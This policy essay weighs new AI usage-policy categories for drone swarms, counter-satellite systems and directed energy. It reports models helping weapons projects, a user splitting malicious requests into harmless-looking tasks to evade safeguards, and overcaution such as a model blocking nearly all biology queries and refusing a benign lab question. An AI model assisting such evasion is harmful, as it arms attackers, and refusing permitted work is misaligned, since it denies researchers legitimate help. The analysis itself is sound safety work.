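Directed energy also covers very different devices. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the feasible power of a laser weapon today at about 150 kilowatts. Some analysts think that 100 kilowatts is enough against drones, rockets and small boats, and that cruise missiles flying across the beam would require about 300. A laser might need a megawatt to stop a ballistic missile. The Pentagon plans to reach 500 kilowatts by 2030 in a smaller and lighter weapon.

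Progress is slow because lasers need so much power and cooling. If a laser turns a third of its electricity into light, a 150-kilowatt beam needs 450 kilowatts of electricity and leaves 300 kilowatts of heat to remove. The power and cooling equipment has to fit on a truck or a ship. Rain, fog, smoke and distance all weaken the beam. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, a laser does more damage the longer it stays on its target, so the weapon also has to track accurately.

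High-power microwaves cover a wider area than a laser beam, so some analysts expect them to work better against many drones at once. A developer that put directed energy in a restrictive category could therefore hinder people trying to stop drone swarms.

American spending suggests that directed-energy weapons are hard to build. Congress provided $1.1 billion for unclassified work on them in the 2024 budget year, yet in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no established procurement programme. In April the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that the military needed hundreds of these weapons and blamed the defence industry for years of neglect, according to The Washington Times (2026). Well-funded contractors have struggled to build them, so a small group with a chatbot is unlikely to succeed soon.

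The US government already uses lasers at home. In February 2026 the border agency fired an anti-drone laser near El Paso, Texas, without coordinating with the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed the city's airspace for several hours. DW, citing unnamed officials, attributed the closure to fears that the laser could endanger aircraft. Michigan Public's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that two weeks later the military shot down one of the border agency's drones with a laser. Both incidents show that a laser can be a hazard to people other than its target, even when no attacker is involved.

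Ordinary lasers cause many more incidents. Pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes on aircraft in the United States in 2025, 14 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). AVweb's *FAA* gives 13,304 for the record year, 2023. The FAA explains that a beam can fill the whole flight deck and temporarily blind the pilot. Its total of injuries since 2010 rose from 328 in the announcement for 2024 to 337 in the one for 2025, which suggests about nine injuries from nearly 11,000 strikes. A crash would be far worse, but a person with a laser pointer doesn't need a model's help to cause one.

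### Where a model could make a difference

The table compares the three technologies on the six questions. The answers are the author's judgements from the evidence above.

| Question | Drone swarms | Counter-satellite systems | Directed energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Tens or hundreds of deaths in one attack | Loss of many satellites and the services that depend on them | Loss of an aircraft; more often, damaged equipment or injured eyes |
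| Who can get the hardware | Almost anyone for drones, far fewer people for explosives | Many people for jammers and computers, a few states for missiles | Anyone for a laser pointer, armed forces and contractors for a weapon |
| Share of the difficulty a model could supply | Large | Large for cyberattack, small for the rest | Small |
| Can a reviewer tell civilian work apart? | Rarely | Often for missiles and jamming, rarely for spacecraft | Usually at weapon power, if the request mentions the power and the target |
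| Can anyone reverse the damage? | No, where people die | Usually for jamming and cyberattack, not for debris | Yes for brief dazzling, no for burns or blindness |
| Do existing rules cover it? | Mostly, when the drones are armed | In part | Mostly |

Swarms stand out on the third question. Kallenborn expected armed groups to find it especially hard to make drones communicate and adapt, and a model that writes the software for this makes it easier. The Russian team was using Claude to write such software.

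A model may help an armed group less than it first appears, because the expertise was never extremely rare. Engineering students at MIT built some of the first swarms. Software is also probably not the only difficulty, since Ukraine has a dozen or more companies working on swarms and constant opportunities to test them, yet by September 2025 it had fielded groups of only three to eight drones. Anthropic's simulations tested one drone at a time, so they can't show how much a model helps with coordination.

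A model is less useful to someone who wants a satellite-killing missile or a laser weapon. It could help write guidance software or check a cooling design, which might save a national laboratory useful time. But the laboratory already has engineers who can do this work, and a small group can't use the advice without a rocket or a powerful beam source.

The three also differ in how much legitimate work a policy that named them would flag by mistake. Jammers have few lawful civilian uses, although engineers who protect receivers need to understand interference. High-power lasers cut and weld metal in factories, but that work doesn't usually involve tracking a moving target outdoors. Formation flight and spacecraft docking are harder to distinguish from hostile uses, because both versions can use identical code until someone adds a warhead or chooses a satellite whose owner hasn't agreed to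 the approach.

Existing rules cover much of the misuse of drone swarms, counter-satellite systems and directed energy. The US Munitions List includes parts of all three, and Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid weapons development. Pointing a laser at an aircraft is a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Rules are weakest for spacecraft that can approach and grab others, because the international ban on weapons in orbit covers only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. For these spacecraft, a usage policy could add little beyond requiring the consent of the other satellite's owner.

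### Scoring the three against OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI has not published a verdict on any of these technologies, so all the judgements in the next table are the author's, made using OpenAI's five criteria of April 2025. A technology as a whole meets a criterion if any part of it does.

| Technology | Criterion | Author's judgement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Plausible | Unclear: a model could write the software, but the attacker needs thousands of armed drones | An armed group acquiring drones on that scale |
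| | Measurable | Meets it: developers can simulate coordination | Simulated scores that fail to predict real flights |
| | Severe | Unclear: one attack would probably kill fewer people | Good evidence that repeated attacks would kill thousands |
| | Net new | Unclear: swarms existed in 2021, but perhaps not for small groups | A trial with and without a model |
| | Instantaneous or irremediable | Meets it: deaths are immediate | Counting many small attacks together, which leaves time to respond |
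| Counter-satellite systems | Plausible | Meets it, through cyberattack | Evidence that models add little against satellite networks |
| | Measurable | Meets it, through existing cyber tests | Scores that fail to predict success against such networks |
| | Severe | Meets it, through debris or a nuclear explosion | Backups that could replace most lost services |
| | Net new | Meets it, if one unskilled person could attack many operators | A trial in which the tools of 2021 do as well |
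| | Instantaneous or irremediable | Meets it: services fail at once, and debris remains | Backups that prevent any immediate loss |
| Directed energy | Plausible | Fails: a model can't supply the power or the beam source | Compact, powerful sources on open sale |
| | Measurable | Unclear: nobody has published a suitable test | Test scores that match laboratory results |
| | Severe | Fails: thousands of casualties are very unlikely | A portable device that could injure crowds |
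| | Net new | Fails: pointers need no model, and states had weapons programmes long before | A small group building a working weapon with a model's help |
| | Instantaneous or irremediable | Meets it: burns and blindness occur at once | Evidence that the main effects are slow and temporary |

Different parts of counter-satellite technology meet different criteria, so its first-place ranking in the table, with all five criteria met, is misleading. The severe harm would come from debris and nuclear weapons, whereas a model could help through cyberattack. The next table gives separate scores for each part, again based on the author's judgements.

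| Criterion | Missile | Attack by spacecraft | Jamming | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | No | No | No | Yes |
| Measurable | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Net new | No | No | No | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single type of counter-satellite system clearly meets all five criteria. An anti-satellite missile could do enormous damage, but the states that have these missiles built them without AI, and other attackers can't get the rockets. That would change if a suitable rocket and interceptor came on the market. Many people can jam satellite signals without a frontier model. Jamming's severity score would change if someone showed that jamming alone could bring down several airliners or close a country's ports for months.

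Cyberattack comes closest, and OpenAI already has a Tracked Category for cybersecurity. Attacking a satellite company's ground network requires many of the skills that OpenAI tests in that category. A developer could add a satellite network to those tests and keep missiles under its general ban. This would cover most of what a model could contribute to a counter-satellite attack without creating a new category.

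The scores also show a weakness in OpenAI's fifth criterion. Harm can meet it by being either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a jammer that can be switched off qualifies as easily as debris that will stay in orbit for decades. A developer that cares about reversibility needs to score it separately from speed.

Unlike counter-satellite systems, drone swarms don't fail any of the five criteria outright, but three of their scores are uncertain. All five scores are based on the same kind of attack. Under OpenAI's rule an uncertain score isn't enough, so swarms would not get a Tracked Category today. But a controlled trial could largely settle whether a model gives a small group a new capability, and the severity score depends heavily on where the developer sets the threshold. An attack with a few hundred armed drones could well meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths in one incident,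 but it almost certainly wouldn't meet OpenAI's, which is in the thousands.

Swarms also involve abilities that deserve different treatment. Keeping eight drones a safe distance apart is ordinary robotics, assigning them to different targets is much more worrying, and letting even one drone select people to kill is dangerous. A developer that tested these abilities separately could leave formation flight unrestricted and concentrate on the choice of targets. This would also cover a single autonomous drone, which a policy on swarms would miss.

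## What harm gets through before a category exists

Anthropic's rules had forbidden weapons work for more than two years when the company caught people using Claude to write weapons software. The safeguards that should have enforced the ban weren't ready. A single figure for the listing lag can't show this, because it combines three delays. The rule lag ends when a developer's written policy covers the danger. The detection lag ends when the developer's classifiers or reviewers can recognise the danger in customers' requests. The testing lag ends when the developer has measured what its models can contribute to the danger.

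### The ban came first

The general ban dates from September 2023. Anthropic's June 2024 policy also prohibited battlefield management applications, in a clause about tracking people. Similar rules against weapons work appear on 283 of 352 platforms, according to ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*.

Detection took longer because Anthropic built classifiers specifically for weapons work only after it had found the misuse. The classifiers were running by 10 September 2026, so Anthropic took at most about four months to detect the Russian drone project, which began in mid-May. Anthropic published its simulated drone tests the same day. Customers were already using Opus 5, the model that hit the most vehicles in them. Anthropic may have tested Opus 5 privately before release, but outsiders had no results to look at.

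A developer that responds to such a case by adding "drone swarms" to its usage policy saves no time, because the policy was the only part of its response that had no delay. Collecting examples for a classifier and building a test of coordination would do more good.

### How long the lags have been

The table covers cases with firm dates. Most rows show the rule lag, because governments publish the dates of their rules but rarely say when they could first detect something.

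| Hazard and rule-maker | Start date and why | End of the lag | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents, Chemical Weapons Convention | 2011, when the convention's scientific advisers considered them | Listing took effect, June 2020 | About 9 years |
| The same, from the first attack in the account above | March 2018, the Salisbury poisoning | Listing took effect, June 2020 | 27 months |
| Dangerous experiments on microbes, US | 2004, when the Fink committee described them | Federal policy, March 2012 | About 8 years |
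| Making horsepox from ordered DNA, US | 2017, when the work became public | Research policy without a list of agents, July 2026 | About 9 years |
| Intrusion software, US | December 2013, when Wassenaar members listed it | American rule took effect, March 2022 | Over 8 years |
| Arming of drones, Anthropic | Mid-May 2026, when the Russian team began | Policy clause took effect, November 2026 | 6 months |
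| Critical cyber ability, OpenAI | August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule it out in Astra | Threshold published, April 2025 | None: the rule came 16 months earlier |

The start dates favour the companies, which look much faster than the governments. Counting Anthropic's lag from the drone attacks of January 2018 would give nearly nine years, but that would be unfair to Anthropic, which didn't yet exist. The Novichok figure would exceed twenty years if it were counted from when Western governments learned of the agents. A developer that wants to measure its own lag accurately should record the date when a member of staff first raises the danger, before anyone knows how the case will turn out.

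The table also leaves out dangers that still have no rule, such as autonomous weapons, for which the lag is still growing.

### Support work that looks ordinary

Besides engineering, weapons programmes need parts, contracts and information, and getting these involves a lot of office work. One of Anthropic's six weapons cases involved a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user wanted German-made magnetometers, oxygen systems for aircrews, and several thousand space-grade wafers for solar cells. Work on the same account also involved encryption systems on Russia's state platform for defence purchases and a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit.

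Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and drafted requests for quotes in three languages. Together with automated browsing tools, it also did much of the administrative work, collecting supplier links for roughly 40 items per tender. Anthropic found that each request seemed mundane on its own. The emails concealed the real buyer, and the user claimed that the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. But the user also had Claude write briefings for the director that explicitly described the aim of evading European trade controls. An investigator reading the whole account could see this purpose, but a classifier reading only the emails would have had little evidence of it.

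Anthropic's current policy bans customers from evading export controls when acquiring or transferring weapons, but a magnetometer isn't a weapon. The separate ban on illegal activity fits this case better. The amount of harm is uncertain because Anthropic couldn't confirm that every end customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry. Most of the help was the kind a procurement clerk would provide.

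The Chinese directed-energy case is even harder to tell from legitimate work, since it relied on public information. The user claimed to be a defence intelligence writer who edited an internal publication and led a team of three. Over dozens of sessions, the user asked about particular weapons, including a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon, made public only days earlier, for use against drone swarms. The user tried to identify the device that generated the microwaves and the company that supplied it, and had Claude map the reported ownership of possible suppliers. According to Anthropic, the goal was to reverse-engineer the weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese systems. Claude also helped compile a 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave programmes.

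A think-tank researcher might ask most of the same questions, but this user's work was intended for senior party, military or state security leaders, and the user kept trying to identify a supplier that someone had deliberately obscured. A directed-energy category limited to building weapons wouldn't prohibit any of this, and one that covered reading about weapons would restrict journalists and arms-control analysts. The case also qualifies the earlier judgement that a model adds little to directed energy, because a model may help little with building a beam weapon but still save a government a good deal of time studying someone else's.

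### New toxins and a detector built for old ones

Developers have built more safeguards for biology than for any other hazard, yet two of Anthropic's five biology cases went ahead largely unhindered. Both involved toxins, which poison people but don't spread from person to person.

In one case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides (short chains of amino acids) from several groups of animals, then developed software that generated new versions with improved characteristics. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas included starting points for both pain-relieving and paralysing compounds. The paralysing ones derived from toxins on the control list of the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate their export controls. The work was part of a state-supported programme.

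In the other case, a researcher used a computer to redesign various toxins for a national research programme, again with mostly medical aims. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to describe these agents vaguely.

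Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this through by design. The company built it to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were skilled researchers working on new compounds. There is good reason to be cautious about blocking such work, because dangerous compounds can have medical uses. Botulinum toxin, for example, which several countries pursued as a weapon, now treats migraines in tiny doses. Anthropic doesn't assert that either researcher meant harm. It closed both accounts because the users were in regions it doesn't serve, a reason that would not have applied to someone doing the same work in a supported country.

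These cases show that someone chooses what a named category includes and what it leaves out. A developer that created a category for drone swarms and trained its detector on quadcopters would probably miss some swarms of drone boats, at least until it added examples of them.

### Small attacks, combinations and other companies' models

Models tend to become useful for small attacks first. In Anthropic's simulated tests, every model could usually drop a payload within five metres of a still target, roughly the distance at which a grenade kills, but none could reliably steer a drone through jamming. An attacker with a few drones and a poorly defended target therefore gets usable help earlier than an army facing electronic defences. A developer that sets its severity threshold at thousands of deaths will focus its tests on the larger danger, which comes later.

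Policies can also miss harm that combines several technologies, because each part may belong to a different team. An Iranian user had Claude help build targeting handbooks on American naval forces from public sources. The handbooks combined ship and aircraft transponder codes, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and names of personnel taken from photo captions. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in ships' satellite terminals and industrial controls. Most of the danger came from having the names and the flaws in one place. Reviewers could miss this if a privacy specialist looked only at the names and a security specialist looked only at the flaws.

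Anthropic met the same problem when it sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Every observation fitted an existing entry. But the catalogue had no entry for how the most dangerous attackers combined these methods, which was to have an AI agent run the whole attack and decide the next step.

Finally, no developer can enforce its policy on a model that people run themselves. Kimi K3, one such model, trailed badly at hitting vehicles in Anthropic's tests but did about as well as the best models at working out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, at least on the easy and medium cases. Tools built with a developer's model can also keep working after the developer bans the user's account. A consultant probably working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering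 about 25 million SIM cards, then ran it on local models. When Anthropic banned the account, the consultant could no longer use Claude for engineering, but the platform kept working.

### What happened when governments banned new drugs

Nobody has measured how quickly people who misuse AI models switch to other hazards after a developer names one, but there are figures for a comparable problem in drug control. Since the 2000s, chemists have sold new psychoactive substances, which are designed to imitate illegal drugs without being covered by the law. By the end of 2019, the European Union's drugs agency was monitoring around 790 of them, more than twice the number of substances under United Nations control, according to *New Psychoactive Substances*.

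Governments can list each banned substance by name, which is legally clear but slow, or ban a whole class by describing a shared chemical structure. Some, including Ireland in 2010 and Britain in 2016, went further and banned supplying almost anything that affects the mind, apart from exempted products.

*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compares the dates of British, Chinese and UN controls with the drugs that laboratories found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. Its counts for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, show how fast substitutes can arrive. China, a main source of novel psychoactive substances, banned the synthetic cannabinoid 5F-ADB by name in 2018. Detections of it fell from 50 that year to 5 in 2019, while detections of three related compounds that China had not yet banned rose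 from 4 to 49.

In May 2021 China banned many synthetic cannabinoids by structure. Detections fell from 112 in 2021 to 14 in 2022, and three of those 14 involved compounds outside the new definition. British law had already covered the earlier compounds, with much less effect. Under Britain's 2016 ban on psychoactive substances in general, detections rose from 19 that year to 87 in 2018, although better screening may explain some of the increase.

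The success of China's class ban may not have lasted. *Tail-less precursors in synthetic cannabinoid production* reports on drugs found in Scottish prisons, where the most common synthetic cannabinoid mostly disappeared after the ban but became the most common again from the beginning of 2023. After its return, it almost always appeared with a precursor, an ingredient used to make it, which suggests that people were finishing the synthesis outside China.

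Users also moved to older or stronger drugs. Detections of new stimulants averaged about 40 a year from 2016 to 2022, down from a peak of 114 in 2015. Over the same period, cocaine detections rose from 502 to 1,779. Rock and colleagues suspect that the bans pushed some users towards cocaine, but they ran no formal statistical tests because the British, Chinese and UN controls came so close together. Prices, policing and fashion also changed, and the study counts only deaths.

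Germany switched from listing individual substances to banning groups of them in November 2016. For *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* (2022), Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues interviewed 113 users, 33 staff of addiction services and 47 police, customs officers and prosecutors about the change. New substances outside the banned groups had appeared. According to users, some people cut down and others took up more dangerous habits. Interviews can't show how common either response was.

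Banning a whole class of drugs seems to slow the supply of substitutes without ending it. Fewer new substances have been reaching Europe's warning system, and *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* attributes this mainly to changes in the law. Kühnl and colleagues also cite Irish research that found fewer disorders from these drugs, and fewer drug-related psychiatric admissions, after Ireland's broad ban.

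### How much of this applies to AI

Designer drugs are a poor comparison for the lag in usage policies. Drug makers redesign a molecule to keep it legal, because legality is part of its appeal to buyers. The Yemeni cell wouldn't have switched from rockets to boats because a usage policy mentioned rockets. People who misuse a model are more likely to describe the work differently or take it to another model. A developer should therefore expect them to switch providers more than weapons, and would miss most of those shifts by watching only for new weapon types.

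The finding about producers applies better to AI. China could restrict supply at the source, whereas Britain mostly restricted people further down the supply chain. An AI developer can likewise restrict its own model at the source, but it has no such control over other developers' models.

Drug researchers, unlike AI developers, also have a count of harm that doesn't come from the companies selling the product. Even that count lags behind the harm, since a laboratory can't report a drug it hasn't screened for. The evidence on AI misuse is much weaker. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted a critic on X who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair for the biology cases, where Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and agents involved. Anthropic gave its reasons, but outsiders still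 can't check whether the toxin work was as worrying as it sounds.

### Would a category have caught these cases?

An opponent of new categories could argue that most of this harm would have got through anyway, and would be right about much of it. A drone category wouldn't flag a request for magnetometers, the toxin work got through a category that already existed, and open-weights models are beyond any developer's control. Cybersecurity is a named hazard with its own detectors, yet an Iranian group still got help with malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks.

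Catching someone does not always stop them, either. After Anthropic blocked the chikungunya grant application and banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator of the platform behind the application returned within days. Claude later gave editorial help with papers from the same research. The papers described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

The reply is weaker where a model supplies the engineering. The four weapons-development cases involved software for guidance, targeting or coordination, which a specialised detector could recognise. There is some evidence from biology that such a detector helps even when users try to avoid it. The bird flu researcher worked on the project for weeks and sent thousands of messages, but only the two weak models helped.

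Before opening a category, a developer could check the reply against its own records by running the stored requests from past cases through a trial detector and noting which one first raised an alarm. If a swarm detector would have flagged the Russian team in its first week, the category would have saved months. If the first alarm came only after the team had loaded its code onto circuit boards, the developer would do better to have the same specialists read whole accounts.

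## What a new category costs

A classifier that would have caught the Russian drone team in its first week could still be a bad one if it also interrupted thousands of people doing ordinary work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer receives 100 million requests in a month and that 100 of them come from people building weapons. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

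The developer could narrow the category, for example from drone coordination in general to software that assigns targets. It could also check the account behind each flagged request, including the customer's employer and earlier requests. In the table, the narrower classifier is assumed to catch 80 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.01 per cent of the rest. The account check is assumed to keep flags on 90 per cent of the harmful requests it receives and clear 98 per cent of the innocent ones.

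| Approach | Harmful requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 95 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Narrower category | 80 | 10,000 | 1 in 126 |
| Original classifier and account check | 86 | 2,000 | 1 in 24 |
| Narrower category and account check | 72 | 200 | 1 in 4 |

Doing both leaves reviewers with 272 flags, but the developer misses 28 harmful requests instead of 5. That loss is smaller than it looks, because a weapons project usually takes many requests and one flag can expose the whole account. Still, the people who avoid being flagged will tend to be the most careful, and an account check reveals little about someone with a clean history, which most of the accounts in the Russian case had.

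A real developer couldn't fill in this table with much confidence, because it often can't tell which requests were harmful. After its month-long review of biology projects, Anthropic still could not be sure whether anyone behind them meant harm, as McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (2026).

The harm from a false flag also depends on how the developer responds to it. A block stops the customer's work, while a switch to a weaker model may only make the answer worse. If the developer just records the flag for a reviewer, the customer loses some privacy but no time. A developer that is unsure of a new detector could start by recording flags and begin blocking only once it knows the error rate.

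### What the published error rates leave out

In 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that Anthropic's classifiers against CBRN weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that flagged only 0.05 per cent of live traffic in a trial. At that rate, 100 million requests would still produce 50,000 flags.

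Much of the improvement came from putting a classifier that is cheap to run in front of a more accurate one. Anthropic explains that the first classifier can raise more false alarms because it doesn't refuse anyone. In one version, it passed about a tenth of the traffic to the second. The final system cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the single large classifier the researchers started with. It also resisted attacks best of all the systems they tested, over more than 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass it. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce false flags without catching fewer attackers, at least in a field where it has had years to collect examples.

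These rates are averages over all customers, most of whom never ask about anything close to a weapon. Suppose a drone classifier wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of a developer's requests, and all the flagged requests come from robotics engineers, who send 0.5 per cent of the total. One in ten of the engineers' requests would then be flagged. If a task takes 20 such requests and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). An engineer who leaves a model to work overnight may find in the morning that it stopped after the third step.

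Each new category also adds its own errors. Ten classifiers that each flag a different 0.05 per cent of traffic would together flag 0.5 per cent, more than the 2025 system did.

### Biologists and the broad block

Anthropic (2025) described its first strong safeguards, launched with Claude Opus 4, as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks related to weapons. It took a much broader approach with Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When the classifier fired, a less capable model answered. Anthropic expected many false alarms, but refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

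The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) reported that Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, found that Fable 5 handed over to the weaker model at the start of essentially every session. In one session, Famulare had typed only "hello".

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Professional biologists had the most to gain from Fable 5, but their requests were still the most often redirected, and Anthropic acknowledged that they couldn't yet use it for their research.

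A small comparison from September suggests that some refusals achieve little. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps laboratories remove human DNA from patients' samples before looking for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models, including Kimi K3, answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the question, scored Opus 5's answer at 75 per cent and the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek at 85 per cent, and the DeepSeek answer cost five cents.

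One question graded by one expert isn't enough to rank the models, but it shows that a good answer was easy to get elsewhere. A developer could look for such cases by sending a sample of its refused requests to open models and having a specialist judge the answers.

Security researchers raised a similar complaint about the export control on intrusion software, which covered work that both defenders and attackers do. It is hard to find similar complaints about AI safeguards from roboticists and aerospace engineers. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards rarely interfere with their work, because Anthropic's weapons classifiers are new.

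### Who qualifies for vetted access

Vetted-access programmes are meant to relieve this problem, but the rules on who can join differ considerably between fields.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is open to individuals as well as organisations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how it started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof. OpenAI named US Bank and the security company Zscaler among the early participants. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, as of June most approved defenders used the general model with more precise safeguards, and a smaller group could apply for a specialised model for authorised test attacks. Participants may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They also can't pass their access on, so a small security company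 can't build it into a product for its customers.

The biology programmes require more. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations whose research purpose fits their mission. The form asks them to confirm that staff can report misconduct, that they have controls against insider misuse, and that a named person oversees the access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets separate conditions for the company's specialised biology model. Organisations with business contracts can apply, as can academic laboratories at American universities. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations elsewhere can also apply, and those without an enterprise account can use a workspace that OpenAI manages.

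Anthropic offers life-science professionals a verification programme with safeguards that permit more biology work. It also told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions.

These conditions exclude many working scientists. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan reported paying for a personal account because the university had no money for an institutional one, and said OpenAI's safeguards had blocked a question about acidity inside infected cells. An American doctoral student in immunology wrote that the safeguards ruled out about half of the student's work. Another user worried that the rules would put researchers in Brazil and other countries with fewer resources further behind. Most people who post on such a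 thread have a grievance, and nobody has checked their claims. But OpenAI concedes part of the point in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which says its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

The doctoral student suggested that OpenAI verify individuals once a year, using background checks, transcripts and published papers. This would show that an applicant is a real biologist, but the people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists too. An institution also has colleagues and managers who might notice misuse and report it. That makes OpenAI's preference for organisations reasonable for the most dangerous biological abilities, but it is much harder to defend for proofreading a manuscript, which another user in the thread could not get done. A lower access tier for verified individuals, like the one in cybersecurity, would address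 many of these complaints.

The weapons section of Anthropic's usage policy mentions no such programme. If a developer created a drone category today, a manufacturer could probably prove its legitimacy with contracts and flight permits. The farming contractor with eight drones might have little to show except a field, and a student team might have even less. Before switching on the detector, a developer that intends to block requests about swarms should decide what evidence it will accept from such people.

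### Specialists' time

A category also takes up the time of people who are hard to replace. Reading the 100,000 false flags in the first example at two minutes each would take one reviewer more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and another 100,000 arrive the next month. Automated reviewers can read most of them for far less money, but someone who knows the field still has to decide the difficult cases and check the automated decisions.

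Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how its safety staff divide their time, so there is only indirect evidence that new categories leave less staff time for existing ones. Improving the Fable 5 biology classifier took several weeks, although it covered a single category in which Anthropic already had years of experience. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the rules before engineers prepared new training data. One threat intelligence team investigated every kind of misuse in Anthropic's September account, from fraud to conventional weapons.

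Developers can hire more people to handle a new category, but this works better for subject specialists than for staff whom all the categories share. A drone engineer hired for a new category takes no time away from the biologists, who couldn't have done the job anyway. Investigators, classifier engineers and testers work across all the categories, so each new one adds to their workload. Some of the work must also be repeated for every model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's cybersecurity programme already covers at least four models and will extend to future ones.

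Anyone proposing a new category should therefore estimate how many hours of this shared work it would need each year and say which existing work it would delay. A category for directed energy, for example, is probably not worth opening if it would delay tests for biological weapons by a month.

### Whether naming a danger advertises it

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote a memo to the group's military chief, Mohammed Atef, about chemical and biological weapons. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell in 2001. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly warning that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials. Al-Qaeda then began a small biological weapons project in Afghanistan, but it is not known to have produced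 a usable weapon.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing to them. An attacker has more possible ways to do damage than time to investigate them. When defenders publicly concentrate on a few, they help the attacker decide which to investigate.

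A usage policy that names drone swarms is a weak advertisement for them by this standard. Anyone who follows the war in Ukraine already knows that drones kill people, and a policy clause doesn't explain how to build a swarm. Nor does it suggest that building one would be easy, as the warnings that impressed al-Zawahiri did. The risk is greater for an obscure technique, such as exploiting a particular weakness in satellites that few people outside the industry have considered. A developer could cover such a technique under a broad public heading and keep the details in internal guidance.

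Publishing test results can reveal more to attackers than publishing a policy does. When Anthropic published its simulated drone tests, it showed which tasks Kimi K3 could already do, so an attacker could learn which model to use and which tasks to avoid. Governments and other developers learned the same thing, and had good reason to want to know. A developer could send the detailed scores to governments and other developers first and publish a summary later, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the developer's decisions.

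Keeping rules internal can go too far. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported strong objections from AI researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards take time to build because they must withstand users' probing. It had chosen hidden ones because it could target them more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

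The episode suggests that a developer can keep its detection rules private but should tell customers when a safeguard has changed an answer. Otherwise, a drone engineer may blame the hardware for errors in the code, or trust deliberately incomplete code. Telling customers does have a drawback. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible classifiers.

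## Who should open, review and close a category

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the people who decide whether to open a category work for the company that would bear its costs. They also know the company's models better than anyone else, so the arrangement is defensible, but outsiders can see little of how they decide.

### Who decides now

OpenAI has the clearest procedure. Under its 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to track a new danger, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees the process.

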